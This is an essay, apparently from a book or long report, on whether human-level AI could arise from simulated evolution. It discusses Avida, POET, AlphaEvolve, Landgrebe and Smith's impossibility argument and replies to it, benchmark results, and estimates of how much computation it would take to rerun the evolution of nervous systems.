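Evolution in Avida can still produce abilities that the experimenters did not directly reward. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, put programs into environments where they could do better by using information about their past. In one population, the programs evolved a way to count their own steps, which improved their fitness only indirectly.

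### Environments that evolve with their inhabitants

A computer could also invent new problems when a fixed list runs out. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried this with a simulated two-legged walker on a two-dimensional obstacle course. Their system starts with flat ground and a controller learning to walk on it. At intervals it copies existing courses with random changes, making steps higher, gaps wider or ground rougher. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current controllers, and favours those least like the courses it already has. An evolutionary method gradually improves each course's own controller. The system also regularly tests controllers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's controller when one from another course does better.

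These transfers mattered. In one case, a controller on flat ground had learned to shuffle with a bent knee, which worked well enough that small changes never improved on it. A copy that moved to a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them. When its descendant returned to the flat ground, it walked better than the original.

POET eventually produced courses so difficult that controllers trained on them from scratch with the same learning method failed. Training controllers on courses that got steadily harder until they matched these usually failed too. The detours through other problems therefore helped POET solve the difficult courses, as the simpler operations had helped in Avida.

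POET stalled because its courses consisted of a few kinds of obstacle, each described by a few numbers. *Enhanced POET* (2020) let the system draw landscapes of almost any shape, and measured progress by counting the new courses it had both invented and solved. The count for the original POET flattened after roughly 20,000 rounds, while the count for the new version was still rising when the run ended at 60,000. But every landscape was still ground for the same two legs to cross, so selection favored no ability except walking. In 2024 a system called OMNI-EPIC loosened this limit by having a language model write the code for new tasks and judge which were interesting. Instead of a fixed list, it relied on a sense of what people find interesting, which the model had learned from their writing.

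### Evolution guided by language models

Language models have also changed variation, the other half of the process. AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, keeps a population of programs and has a language model rewrite the promising ones. An automatic evaluator then scores the results, and the best go back into the population. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the changes are educated guesses rather than random errors like those in Avida.

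Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7 per cent of their computing capacity. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports results on 67 problems, for which AlphaEvolve mostly rediscovered the best known answers and improved several. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, so the method does not depend on Google's software.

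These successes all rely on a good evaluator. Suppose someone wants to place as many dots as possible on a 3-by-3 grid so that no four of them form the corners of an upright rectangle. The maximum is six. A few lines of code can count the dots and reject any grid that contains a rectangle, so a computer can check a candidate reliably in a fraction of a second. The Zarankiewicz problem generalizes this task to grids and forbidden patterns of any size, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an AlphaEvolve-style search on it.

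In practice, people do more than write the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to find faster code for a kind of encryption that lets computers work on data without decoding it. A programmer gives the system expert instructions, a first program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only when they saw early results. The experts ruled out bad solutions by hand, as a natural environment does for organisms without anyone's help.

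*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap, clear and reliable evaluators, so general intelligence is not the only area that lacks such a test.

Unlike Avida, AlphaEvolve uses a language model trained on human writing, which is a product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution in a natural environment and thousands of years of culture. A system that starts from that writing may not need to recreate the pressures that made our ancestors intelligent, but then it is no longer an example of intelligence evolving from scratch.

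### Measuring open-endedness

Avida clearly stopped after nine operations, but it is harder to show that a system will never stop. In 1998 Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed a test. Each component of an evolving system, such as a gene in a simulation or a family of animals in the fossil record, gets a counter that goes up by one for every period the component survives. A gene that appears in period 10 and is still there in period 60 has a count of about 50.

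A gene can also persist by luck, so the researchers run a "shadow" of the simulation with births and deaths at the same times but parents chosen at random. Only counts above those in the shadow are evidence that a gene is useful. The researchers ask whether useful new components keep appearing, and whether total accumulated activity keeps growing or levels off. By this test, the fossil record showed unbounded growth, but Echo, a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight and trade, did not.

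In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that one artificial system, Geb, had met the criteria for unbounded evolution. Geb is a world of simulated creatures with neural networks that fight and mate. In 2019 he found that its most complex creatures kept getting more complex only when he enlarged both the world and the maximum size of the networks. Even then, complexity grew slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the smaller limit. For example, if a population of 1,000 reached a complexity of 30 and every tenfold increase in population added 10, reaching 60 would take a million creatures and reaching 90 would take a billion.

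The test also measures only whether new components keep appearing and lasting, not what they do, so an endless series of new fighting tactics would pass. Hannun mentions measures based on compression as a way to recognise interesting behaviour. A blank screen compresses to almost nothing and random noise hardly compresses at all, so a useful measure has to identify behaviour between these extremes.

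Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 that a system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things that she can't yet predict, but that become easier to predict the more of its history she studies. Television static fails this test because studying it doesn't make it easier to predict, which is also why it doesn't reward Schmidhuber's curious robot. By this definition, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended for human players, who were surprised by its moves and then learned from them. But AlphaGo played only Go, so a system can pass the test without being on a path to general intelligence. No artificial system has yet produced a long series of new *kinds* of ability, as the biosphere has. It may be impossible to prove that any system would keep doing this forever, since every experiment ends.

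### Competitors and open networks

The most promising reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that people don't have to design the evolutionary pressure, because competitors can supply it, as parasites did in Tierra. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* tested this idea in Avida by letting host programs evolve together with parasites. These hosts became much more complex than hosts that evolved without parasites. As parasites evolved to infect the common hosts, hosts that performed more complex operations escaped infection. The hosts' genomes also became better at producing useful new variants.

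In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned by trial and error, without evolving. The only rewards were for hiding and finding, plus a penalty for leaving the play area. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then locked the ramps in place. The seekers discovered that they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not foreseen. In the sixth and last stage, the hiders learned to lock every box first.

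Competition can therefore produce strategies that nobody specified in advance, but it doesn't guarantee progress. A population playing rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same strategies forever without improving. Hannun notes that systems that learn by playing against themselves usually settle at a fixed point when their environment stays the same. In nature, competitors fight over a large environment that is always changing, partly because of their own actions.

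Researchers have also run evolving programs in an environment that no one designed as a whole. In the late 1990s, Ray ran a version of Tierra on a network of computers in several countries. Its programs could move between machines to use spare processor time, which rose and fell as people used their computers. Ray and his colleague Joseph Hart began with programs made of two kinds of cell. The division of labour between the two kinds survived evolution, but no third kind evolved in the runs they reported.

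AI agents that use the internet today have a much richer environment, with websites that change without notice, people who want different things, and other agents. Roli and colleagues would say that this makes no difference, because the agent is still running an algorithm. But their argument about robots depends on there being no sign of progress before the final goal, and on the internet partial success is often rewarded. For example, an agent that finds a cheaper flight is useful even if it can't yet plan a holiday.

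So machines are no longer limited to artificial environments. But an environment leads to evolution only if variants that cope better with it leave more copies as a result, and developers mostly decide which versions of commercial agents to copy. Evolution on the internet would also be slow, because an agent that has to wait for a person to answer an email may need a day for a single trial, while a simulated walker can finish one in seconds. A computer can therefore run the fewest generations in the environments most like the one in which we evolved.

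## The objection that evolution cannot be modelled on a computer

Even if engineers could give machines both a drive to survive and a rich world to compete in, Landgrebe and Smith would still object. Everything a computer does is mathematics, and they think no existing mathematics can adequately model living things. They argue this at length for the brain, then extend it to evolution in a couple of sentences.

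### The case against emulating the brain

In the foreword to their book, Landgrebe and Smith give an argument that runs, slightly shortened, as follows:

1. Human-level AI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to ours.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
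4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. Therefore, human-level AI is impossible.

They infer that superintelligence is impossible too, because a machine that set out to build a better machine would at first need people's help and would have to persuade them to give it, which only human-level AI could do.

Landgrebe and Smith require the model in step 3 to be "synoptic and adequate", meaning good enough for engineers to build a system that meets the requirements for emulating intelligence. Simon takes this to mean that the model's predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. A model of only one part or aspect does not qualify. For example, physiologists can describe roughly how the body regulates blood pressure but do not, according to Landgrebe and Smith, understand essential hypertension, the common form of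 high blood pressure that has no single known cause.

Landgrebe and Smith's book distinguishes three kinds of impossibility. A thing is technically impossible if we lack the technology for it. Their example is getting more energy out of controlled nuclear fusion than goes in. (In December 2022, four months after the book came out, a laser experiment in California got more energy from its fuel than the lasers delivered, though far less than they drew from the grid.) A thing is physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics. The third kind is mathematical. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, and a faster computer would not change this. Landgrebe and Smith mean mainly this third kind when they call human-level AI impossible.

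Their example of physical impossibility, that no object can get anywhere by swimming in a very thick fluid, overstates the theorem they cite. That theorem, from the physicist Edward Purcell, rules out only swimmers whose strokes look the same in reverse, like a scallop opening and closing its shell. Water is effectively that thick to a bacterium, yet *E. coli* swims through it by turning corkscrew-shaped tails. A proof that one method fails does not rule out the others, so the claim in step 2 that emulation is the only method needs separate support.

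Step 4 has better evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader, points out that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a millimetre-long roundworm and still cannot model its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith mention experiments on learning in harnessed honeybees, where nobody has an exact model that holds for several laboratories, even when they all use exactly the same set-up.

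### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour we can capture in equations. Machines are logic systems, and the solar system is very nearly one. Simon lists seven features of complex systems from the book, including drivenness and chaos (the tendency of small differences to grow into large ones), and the 2021 paper relies on three of them.

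One is a variable phase space. A system's phase space contains all the states it can be in, with one dimension for each variable. A pendulum has two variables, its angle and its speed, and these stay the same however long it swings. When a child learns to swim or play tag, describing what she can now do takes new variables, which a model built on the old ones does not include.

Another reason given is non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one member for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the members at once. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith illustrated a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average factor is 1.05, so her expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a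 round. If she starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, her expected wealth is about £13,000, because a few possible outcomes are enormous, but the typical result is 52 pence.

The third is context-dependence. A housefly copes well in the open but cannot adapt to a window pane, and it behaves erratically behind one. A car works the same way wherever there is oxygen, gravity and fairly even ground.

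These features are a problem for machine learning. A learning program reduces its errors on a set of examples, and we can expect it to do as well on new cases only if they come from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing, so the new cases never quite match the examples.

However, the gamble shows that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling. Two numbers and a coin describe the game completely, and a short program can simulate a million players. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. Those systems are hard to model because we do not know their rules, or because the rules change. Unlike Turing's theorem, this is a question about our knowledge.

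### From brains to evolution

In the coda to their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that even if we knew how to emulate evolution, we would not need to, because intelligent life is less complex than evolution and intelligence would therefore be much easier to emulate than evolution "en bloc". If they are right, emulating evolution is either impossible or unnecessary for creating artificial intelligence.

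The objection holds against one project, simulating the history of life on Earth accurately enough to predict it. Because that history includes every brain that has ever existed, anyone who could simulate it that accurately could also emulate a brain directly.

But starting a process can be far easier than designing its results. In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A beginner can program this in an afternoon. One starting pattern of five live cells grows and throws off fragments for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The beginner can run it without being able to predict what step 500 will look like or draw it by hand. Similarly, Ray could start Tierra without knowing how to write a hyper-parasite. Landgrebe and Smith's comparison of difficulty assumes that anyone who can run a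 process can also build its products, which these examples contradict.

Even so, a simple process won't necessarily produce intelligence. Most simple processes never produce anything interesting, and how much computing a successful one would need is a separate question.

Simon distinguishes between copying a particular thing and making another thing of the same type. No model will predict exactly when and where a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but we can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Simon applies this distinction to brains, and it fits evolution even better because Chalmers, as he told his commentators, does not need a copy of Earth's own history. Simon adds that somebody still has to show that making another thing of the same type is possible.

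### Modelling selection and undergoing it

In the earlier example of programs A and B, the formula 1.1ⁿ is a model of selection. It predicts how far the As will outnumber the Bs, and it will be wrong if, for example, a fault makes the As crash once they fill half the memory. The programs themselves undergo selection rather than predict it, because the computer actually copies and deletes them. If the As crash, the Bs recover, whether or not anyone expected it.

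Landgrebe and Smith object that we do not understand evolutionary pressure and cannot model it. This would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to forecast the outcome of evolution, but an engineer who evolves robot controllers does not try to forecast it.

In a 2024 reply to essays about their book, Landgrebe and Smith denied that a machine could evolve, because people engineer machines from models with a constant phase space. This is true of a computer if we describe it bit by bit, since a memory of a million bits always has the same million variables. But by their own account, the variables depend on how we model a system and on the level of detail we choose, which is why they can treat a steam engine as simple or complex. If we describe Tierra's memory as a population of programs, it gains new variables when parasites and resistance to them appear. Living things evolve even though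 they too consist of particles whose basic kinds do not change.

A claim they made in 2021 weakens the objection further. They anticipated the reply that engineers build neural networks by trial and error, without a mathematical model. They answered that a trained network does have a model, because it runs on a computer and is therefore identical to some algorithm, however large. An evolved program has a model in the same sense. If this kind of model is enough, nobody needs to have it before the search starts, because the search produces it along with the program.

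The objection does apply to the environment in which the programs evolve. A simulated creature that escapes simulated predators has adapted to its programmer's idea of a predator, and it may be helpless against a real one. To evolve something that copes with the real world, people need either a simulation that resembles it in the ways that matter or programs that interact with the real world directly, which is slow.

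### Whether an imperfect model would do

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2023) separates two readings of "we cannot model complex systems". It could mean that no method known today can do it, or that no method ever could. Turing proved a claim of the second kind. Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim but support only the first, with phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics" and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. He replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

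Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith ask too much of a model. He distinguishes simulation, in which a machine gives the same outputs as a person, from emulation, in which it also goes through the same steps. He argues that simulation is enough for human-level AI, and that the outputs need only fall somewhere in the wide range of human ability. Models always leave things out, which is partly why they are useful. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know the air temperature and would only be distracted by the position of every atom. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who proves that no ladder can reach the moon and concludes that nobody will get there.

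Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never asked for perfection. They argued that we have no idea how to emulate, at any level of exactness, even a parrot looking for food in an unfamiliar situation. They attributed the limit to human mathematical skill, which can describe regularities but not irregularities, and called its basis "almost certainly" biological.

This reply weakens their objection, because a limit on human mathematicians is not a limit on mathematics and does not obviously apply to a program that nobody wrote. Natural selection, for example, produced the parrot without any mathematical skill.

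Rapaport also noticed that Landgrebe and Smith rely on a textbook, by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, that describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that we will never understand them. Landgrebe and Smith answered that the textbook refers to algorithms that run in nature, whose laws we cannot work out in full. But a programmer can run a rule without working out its consequences.

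Simon's main criticism is that the 2021 paper requires an intelligent machine to cope with surroundings full of complex systems, when it is unclear that people can do so themselves. People are not very good at dealing with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and their best tools for hurricanes are imperfect computer models. Either such flawed approximations count as coping, in which case machines can cope too, or they don't, and people can't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith address a related argument, which concludes that brains are not computers. They agree that it is flawed but say it is not theirs. They add that people can apply their intelligence to any subject, while machines have neither this ability nor a will. This restates their conclusion but does not explain why coping would need a better model than the ones people have.

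### Machines that nobody planned

In *What is a machine?*, Stefan Schulz, who works in medical informatics, and Janna Hastings accept most of the argument. They agree that nobody can emulate a brain and that programs on today's digital computers cannot reproduce every aspect of human intelligence, but they think intelligent machines could evolve.

Schulz and Hastings imagine an older civilisation, itself made of inorganic matter, whose engineers built microscopic machines out of carbon compounds. The machines could copy themselves and change. Some drifted through space in frozen matter, reached Earth and evolved into us. They think this very improbable, but if it had happened, engineers would have brought about human intelligence without any model of a human brain. They define a machine as an artefact or something that has evolved from one, so in this story we would be machines.

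Engineers who plan self-replicating equipment for space already discuss the chance that it will evolve, and they regard this as a danger to prevent.

Landgrebe and Smith called such thought experiments close to science fiction. They define a machine as a logic system that people plan for an intended behaviour, so anything that evolves beyond its plan is no longer a machine. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't determine what could exist, and Schulz and Hastings had already said that such a system would fall outside it. The weakness in Schulz and Hastings's example is instead that its evolving machines are physical objects, and by conceding the point about digital computers they give up the case that Chalmers cares about most.

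The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland endorses the impossibility claim without their reservation about evolving machines. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, uses one of the book's examples, the length of a pause in conversation. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and on whether one of them has just looked at his phone. He concludes that no program will master language, because a computer is not in the world. He also writes that Chalmers confuses organisms with machines, which responds to Chalmers's argument from brain emulation but does not address the argument from evolution. Fjelland rejects the book's title because he thinks machines too stupid to count as intelligent could still rule the world through what they do to us.

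### How the 2021 test cases turned out

In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith applied their reasoning to particular tasks. The systems that have since attempted these tasks mostly learned from data and did not evolve, but Landgrebe and Smith meant their reasoning to cover any program.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a program trained on recorded conversations would fail in the next conversation or one soon after, in a way that showed it could not meet basic human expectations. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people exchange typed messages for five minutes with a person and a program at once, and then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, participants judged it to be the person 73 per cent of the time. That result is hard to reconcile with a failure to meet basic expectations. Landgrebe and Smith also said that no program would keep up spontaneous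 conversation over a longer period, and five minutes is too short to test this.

Landgrebe and Smith observed that chatbots still seemed unable to book a flight without extra effort from the customer. This was fair in 2021 and for some time afterwards. In 2024 the best models completed fewer than half the tasks in τ-bench, a test in which they serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had helped a customer whose cheap ticket did not allow changes but did allow an upgrade. The model suggested upgrading first and then changing the flight. The test counted this as a failure because its makers had not thought of that solution. Anthropic chose the example, but it is the kind of unplanned response that Landgrebe and Smith thought machines could not produce.

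*Driving in San Francisco.* They described a flock of birds flying low over the road while a child runs after a ball, and a confused pedestrian stumbling through fog. They argued that nobody can collect adequate training data because such situations can always bring in something new. In June 2024 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxis in the city to everyone. The following year its researchers reported that its cars had had far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in several American cities. New situations still cause trouble. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation to the company's remote staff that some of them blocked the streets while they waited. The company suspended the service. So the 2021 paper identified a real weakness, but it did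 not rule out safer driving overall. Waymo's figures come from cities, so they do not cover the paper's other setting, the mountain passes around Lake Tahoe.

Trained systems "do not generalise", they wrote, even the large models that companies adapt to many uses. A well-known test of this is ARC, a collection of puzzles, each with its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few pairs of coloured grids and then apply. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten's reviewer thought that machines were still far from solving them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version.

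Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no machine has the full range of human abilities. But they predicted the failures from their premises, and if a changing world made adequate performance impossible, these systems should have done much worse.

### Simulated physics

Astral Codex Ten's reviewer argued against the book that physics gives a more general reason to think machines could be intelligent. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Simulating a quantum system this way takes a quantum computer. If the principle holds, a computer could simulate a brain, because a brain is a physical system.

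In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith gave three answers. First, the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. Second, a simulation needs the right equations and the starting state. For a brain, that state includes some 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy, and nobody can measure all that. Third, even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events, and would not be a model that predicts an open environment.

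The first answer is correct. The second is a strong argument against copying a particular person's brain, but it has less force against evolution, because a great many other starting states would presumably have done as well as the exact, unrecorded one in which life on Earth began. Landgrebe and Smith also state that they do not call the workings of a complex system uncomputable once somebody knows them, only that nobody can obtain the model. Their position therefore allows that an intelligent program could exist, so the question is how to find it, and selection can find programs that nobody could have written.

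The third answer would also rule out human intelligence. A living person is a single course of events too, and has no predictive model of an open environment. If that does not stop her from being intelligent, it should not stop an exact simulation of her from being intelligent.

They take a similar approach to the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as we like. They rightly point out that this shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. They add that in a changing world there may be no stable function to approximate. They then define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such a world "without any preparation". But a brain has been prepared by childhood and, before that, by hundreds of millions of years of selection in changing surroundings.

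### The benchmark scores they dispute

The rest of the 2026 paper is about test scores, and much of it concerns SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests on which the Darwin Gödel Machine improved. OpenAI stopped reporting results on this test in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

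The two findings bias scores in opposite directions. A model that remembers a solution scores higher than its ability warrants. But many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, so a model that failed them may have been better than its score. Landgrebe and Smith mention this but still treat the whole audit as evidence against the models.

They also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor designed to limit such leaks, on which leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out in 2025, compared with over 70 per cent on the older test. They concede that its greater difficulty explains some of the gap. They do not mention later results. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 57 per cent on the public part of the new test.

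Their criticism of two other kinds of test is sound. MMLU-Pro and GPQA consist of expert multiple-choice questions, and the answers can leak from the web into training data. In one experiment, commercial models could guess incorrect answer options that researchers had hidden from them, which suggests that the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect such leaks. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, allowed some companies to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of general intelligence.

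The paper does not discuss the ARC puzzles, FrontierMath (a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems), or the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Objections based on leaked questions do not automatically apply to tests whose questions are secret. Landgrebe and Smith warn that a faulty test cannot show that an ability is missing, and that their audit of the evidence does not prove their thesis.

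They do, however, predict that machines will fail if people test them on material that was absent from training, keep renewing it and stop developers from optimising for it. The closest test so far is probably ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when it could use OpenAI's own method of managing its memory. The rise goes against the prediction, although six months is long enough for developers to start optimising for the games. The gap between Astra's two scores supports their narrower point that a score can depend heavily on how the test is set up.

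## How much computation and luck the evolutionary route would need

Even if selection on a computer could in principle produce human-level intelligence, someone would have to pay for the computing, and it might also take a great deal of luck. If the computing cost more than people could ever pay, Chalmers's second premise, that we can do before long what evolution did, could be true only if we used some other method.

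### Adding up the work of nervous systems

The usual estimate treats every nervous system that has ever lived as a small computer:

total operations = seconds since nervous systems appeared × operations per second in all of them

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10⁴¹ is a 1 followed by 41 zeros, and 10⁴² is ten times as large.

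Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used this method in 2020 to forecast when people could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She drew on biology for six possible measures of the computation required. According to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, one of them, the lifetime anchor, counts only the computation a single human brain does while it matures. The evolution anchor counts all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10 per cent. She warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that her estimates were "very much in flux".

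*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's derivation. She noticed that tiny animals do about as much computing in total as large ones. Perhaps 10²¹ nematode worms are alive at any time, and at 10,000 operations a second each, they perform 10²⁵ operations a second together. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, perform about 7 × 10²⁴. But there were far fewer people for most of our history, so she took the worm as the average ancestor. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.

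Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, a generous figure, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with one that reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically.

| | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons |
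|---|---|---|
| Time | 10¹⁶ seconds | 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds (a billion years) |
| Population | 10²¹ worms | 10²⁵ neurons |
| Operations per second | 10,000 per worm | 1,000 per neuron |
| Operations per second, all together | 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |
| Total | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

The totals differ by a factor of about 3,000. A nematode has some 300 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 30 times fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom assumed, and each neuron needs about 30 times less computation. The rest of the difference comes from the lengths of time assumed.

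Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer replaying the whole billion years in one year would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on the neuron model. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because their least demanding model, at one operation a second per neuron, gives 10³⁴. With that correction, their totals run from about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, and Cotra's total falls just below that range.

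### How far away that is

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies rarely publish these figures, so there may well have been a larger one. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times Grok 4's, a gap of 14.3 powers of ten. Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons is 17.8 powers of ten above Grok 4's.

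Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. At that rate, the gap shrinks by about 0.7 orders of magnitude each year.

| Growth per year | Years to reach 10⁴¹ | Years to reach 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20 | 25 |
| 4 times | 24 | 30 |
| 3 times | 30 | 37 |
| 2.6 times | 34 | 43 |

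The lower rows are more realistic. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects that runs could stop getting longer after 2027. Without that contribution, fivefold growth would fall to roughly threefold. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026.

Even threefold growth can't go on for thirty years, because there isn't enough energy. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ operations would take 7 × 10²⁸ joules, more than 100 million times what the whole world uses in a year. Better chips won't make up the difference. In the forum discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* (2022), a commenter calculated that a graphics chip of that year used only about 200 times the minimum energy needed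 for reliable switching. A chip that reached this minimum would still need the world's entire energy supply for hundreds of thousands of years. So nobody is going to simulate evolution neuron by neuron, and the evolutionary route depends on finding a version that needs far less computation.

### The cost of a world to live in

Both totals include the computation done by brains but leave out the computation needed to simulate the surroundings those brains responded to. Sempere compares this to counting the computation used to run AlphaGo but not the computation used to keep track of the Go board. He did not know how large the error was. For scale, the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer that performs 6 × 10¹⁶ a second models only the atmosphere.

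Both figures are small compared with the 10²⁵ operations a second that Cotra's worms perform. But the total depends on how many creatures can share a world. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the game would take 50 million times as much computation as the worm, and the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations. A commenter on Sempere's post thought the environment could be much simpler, because creatures might evolve by playing simple games for an enormously long time. Avida and POET are some evidence against this, since both stalled in their simple worlds.

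Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, spent about 15 hours trying to identify the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up. They thought any answer would replace a measurement of what evolution took with a guess about what it might have taken. The estimates they collected include one of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the Earth molecule by molecule. They also summarise a review by Jennifer Lin, who points out that rerunning evolution would require a set of possible brain designs as varied as the one evolution searched, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to their world.

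Their own estimate starts from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and converts it into operations at the efficiency of the human body. The result is 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, within a factor of five of Cotra's estimate. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the result depends heavily on assumptions about how much of the energy to credit to evolution and how efficiently organisms used it.

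### What could make it cheaper

Natural selection was an inefficient way to find intelligence because it didn't select for intelligence as such. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so more intelligent variants often lost out. Where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to become useful. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom expect an engineer to avoid these inefficiencies easily by scoring candidates on reasoning and gradually making the problems harder.

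An engineer could also use shorter tests than natural selection, which tests each animal over its whole lifetime. If a one-minute test could replace a twenty-year life, it would cut the computation by a factor of about ten million. But human intelligence appears only after years of learning. Simulating a human brain for twenty years at 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 6 × 10²³ operations. The computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for about 800 such simulations, or four rounds of the robot engineer's loop with its 200 candidates.

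A third way to reduce the computation is to start late. If someone already had programs as capable as the apes we descend from, they would need to repeat only the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. With a million individuals alive at a time and a human-sized brain for each, this would take about 2 × 10³⁵ operations. That is half a million times less than Cotra's total but still 400 million times more than it took to train Grok 4. Systems such as AlphaEvolve start even further along, but they can do so because their language models were trained on human writing.

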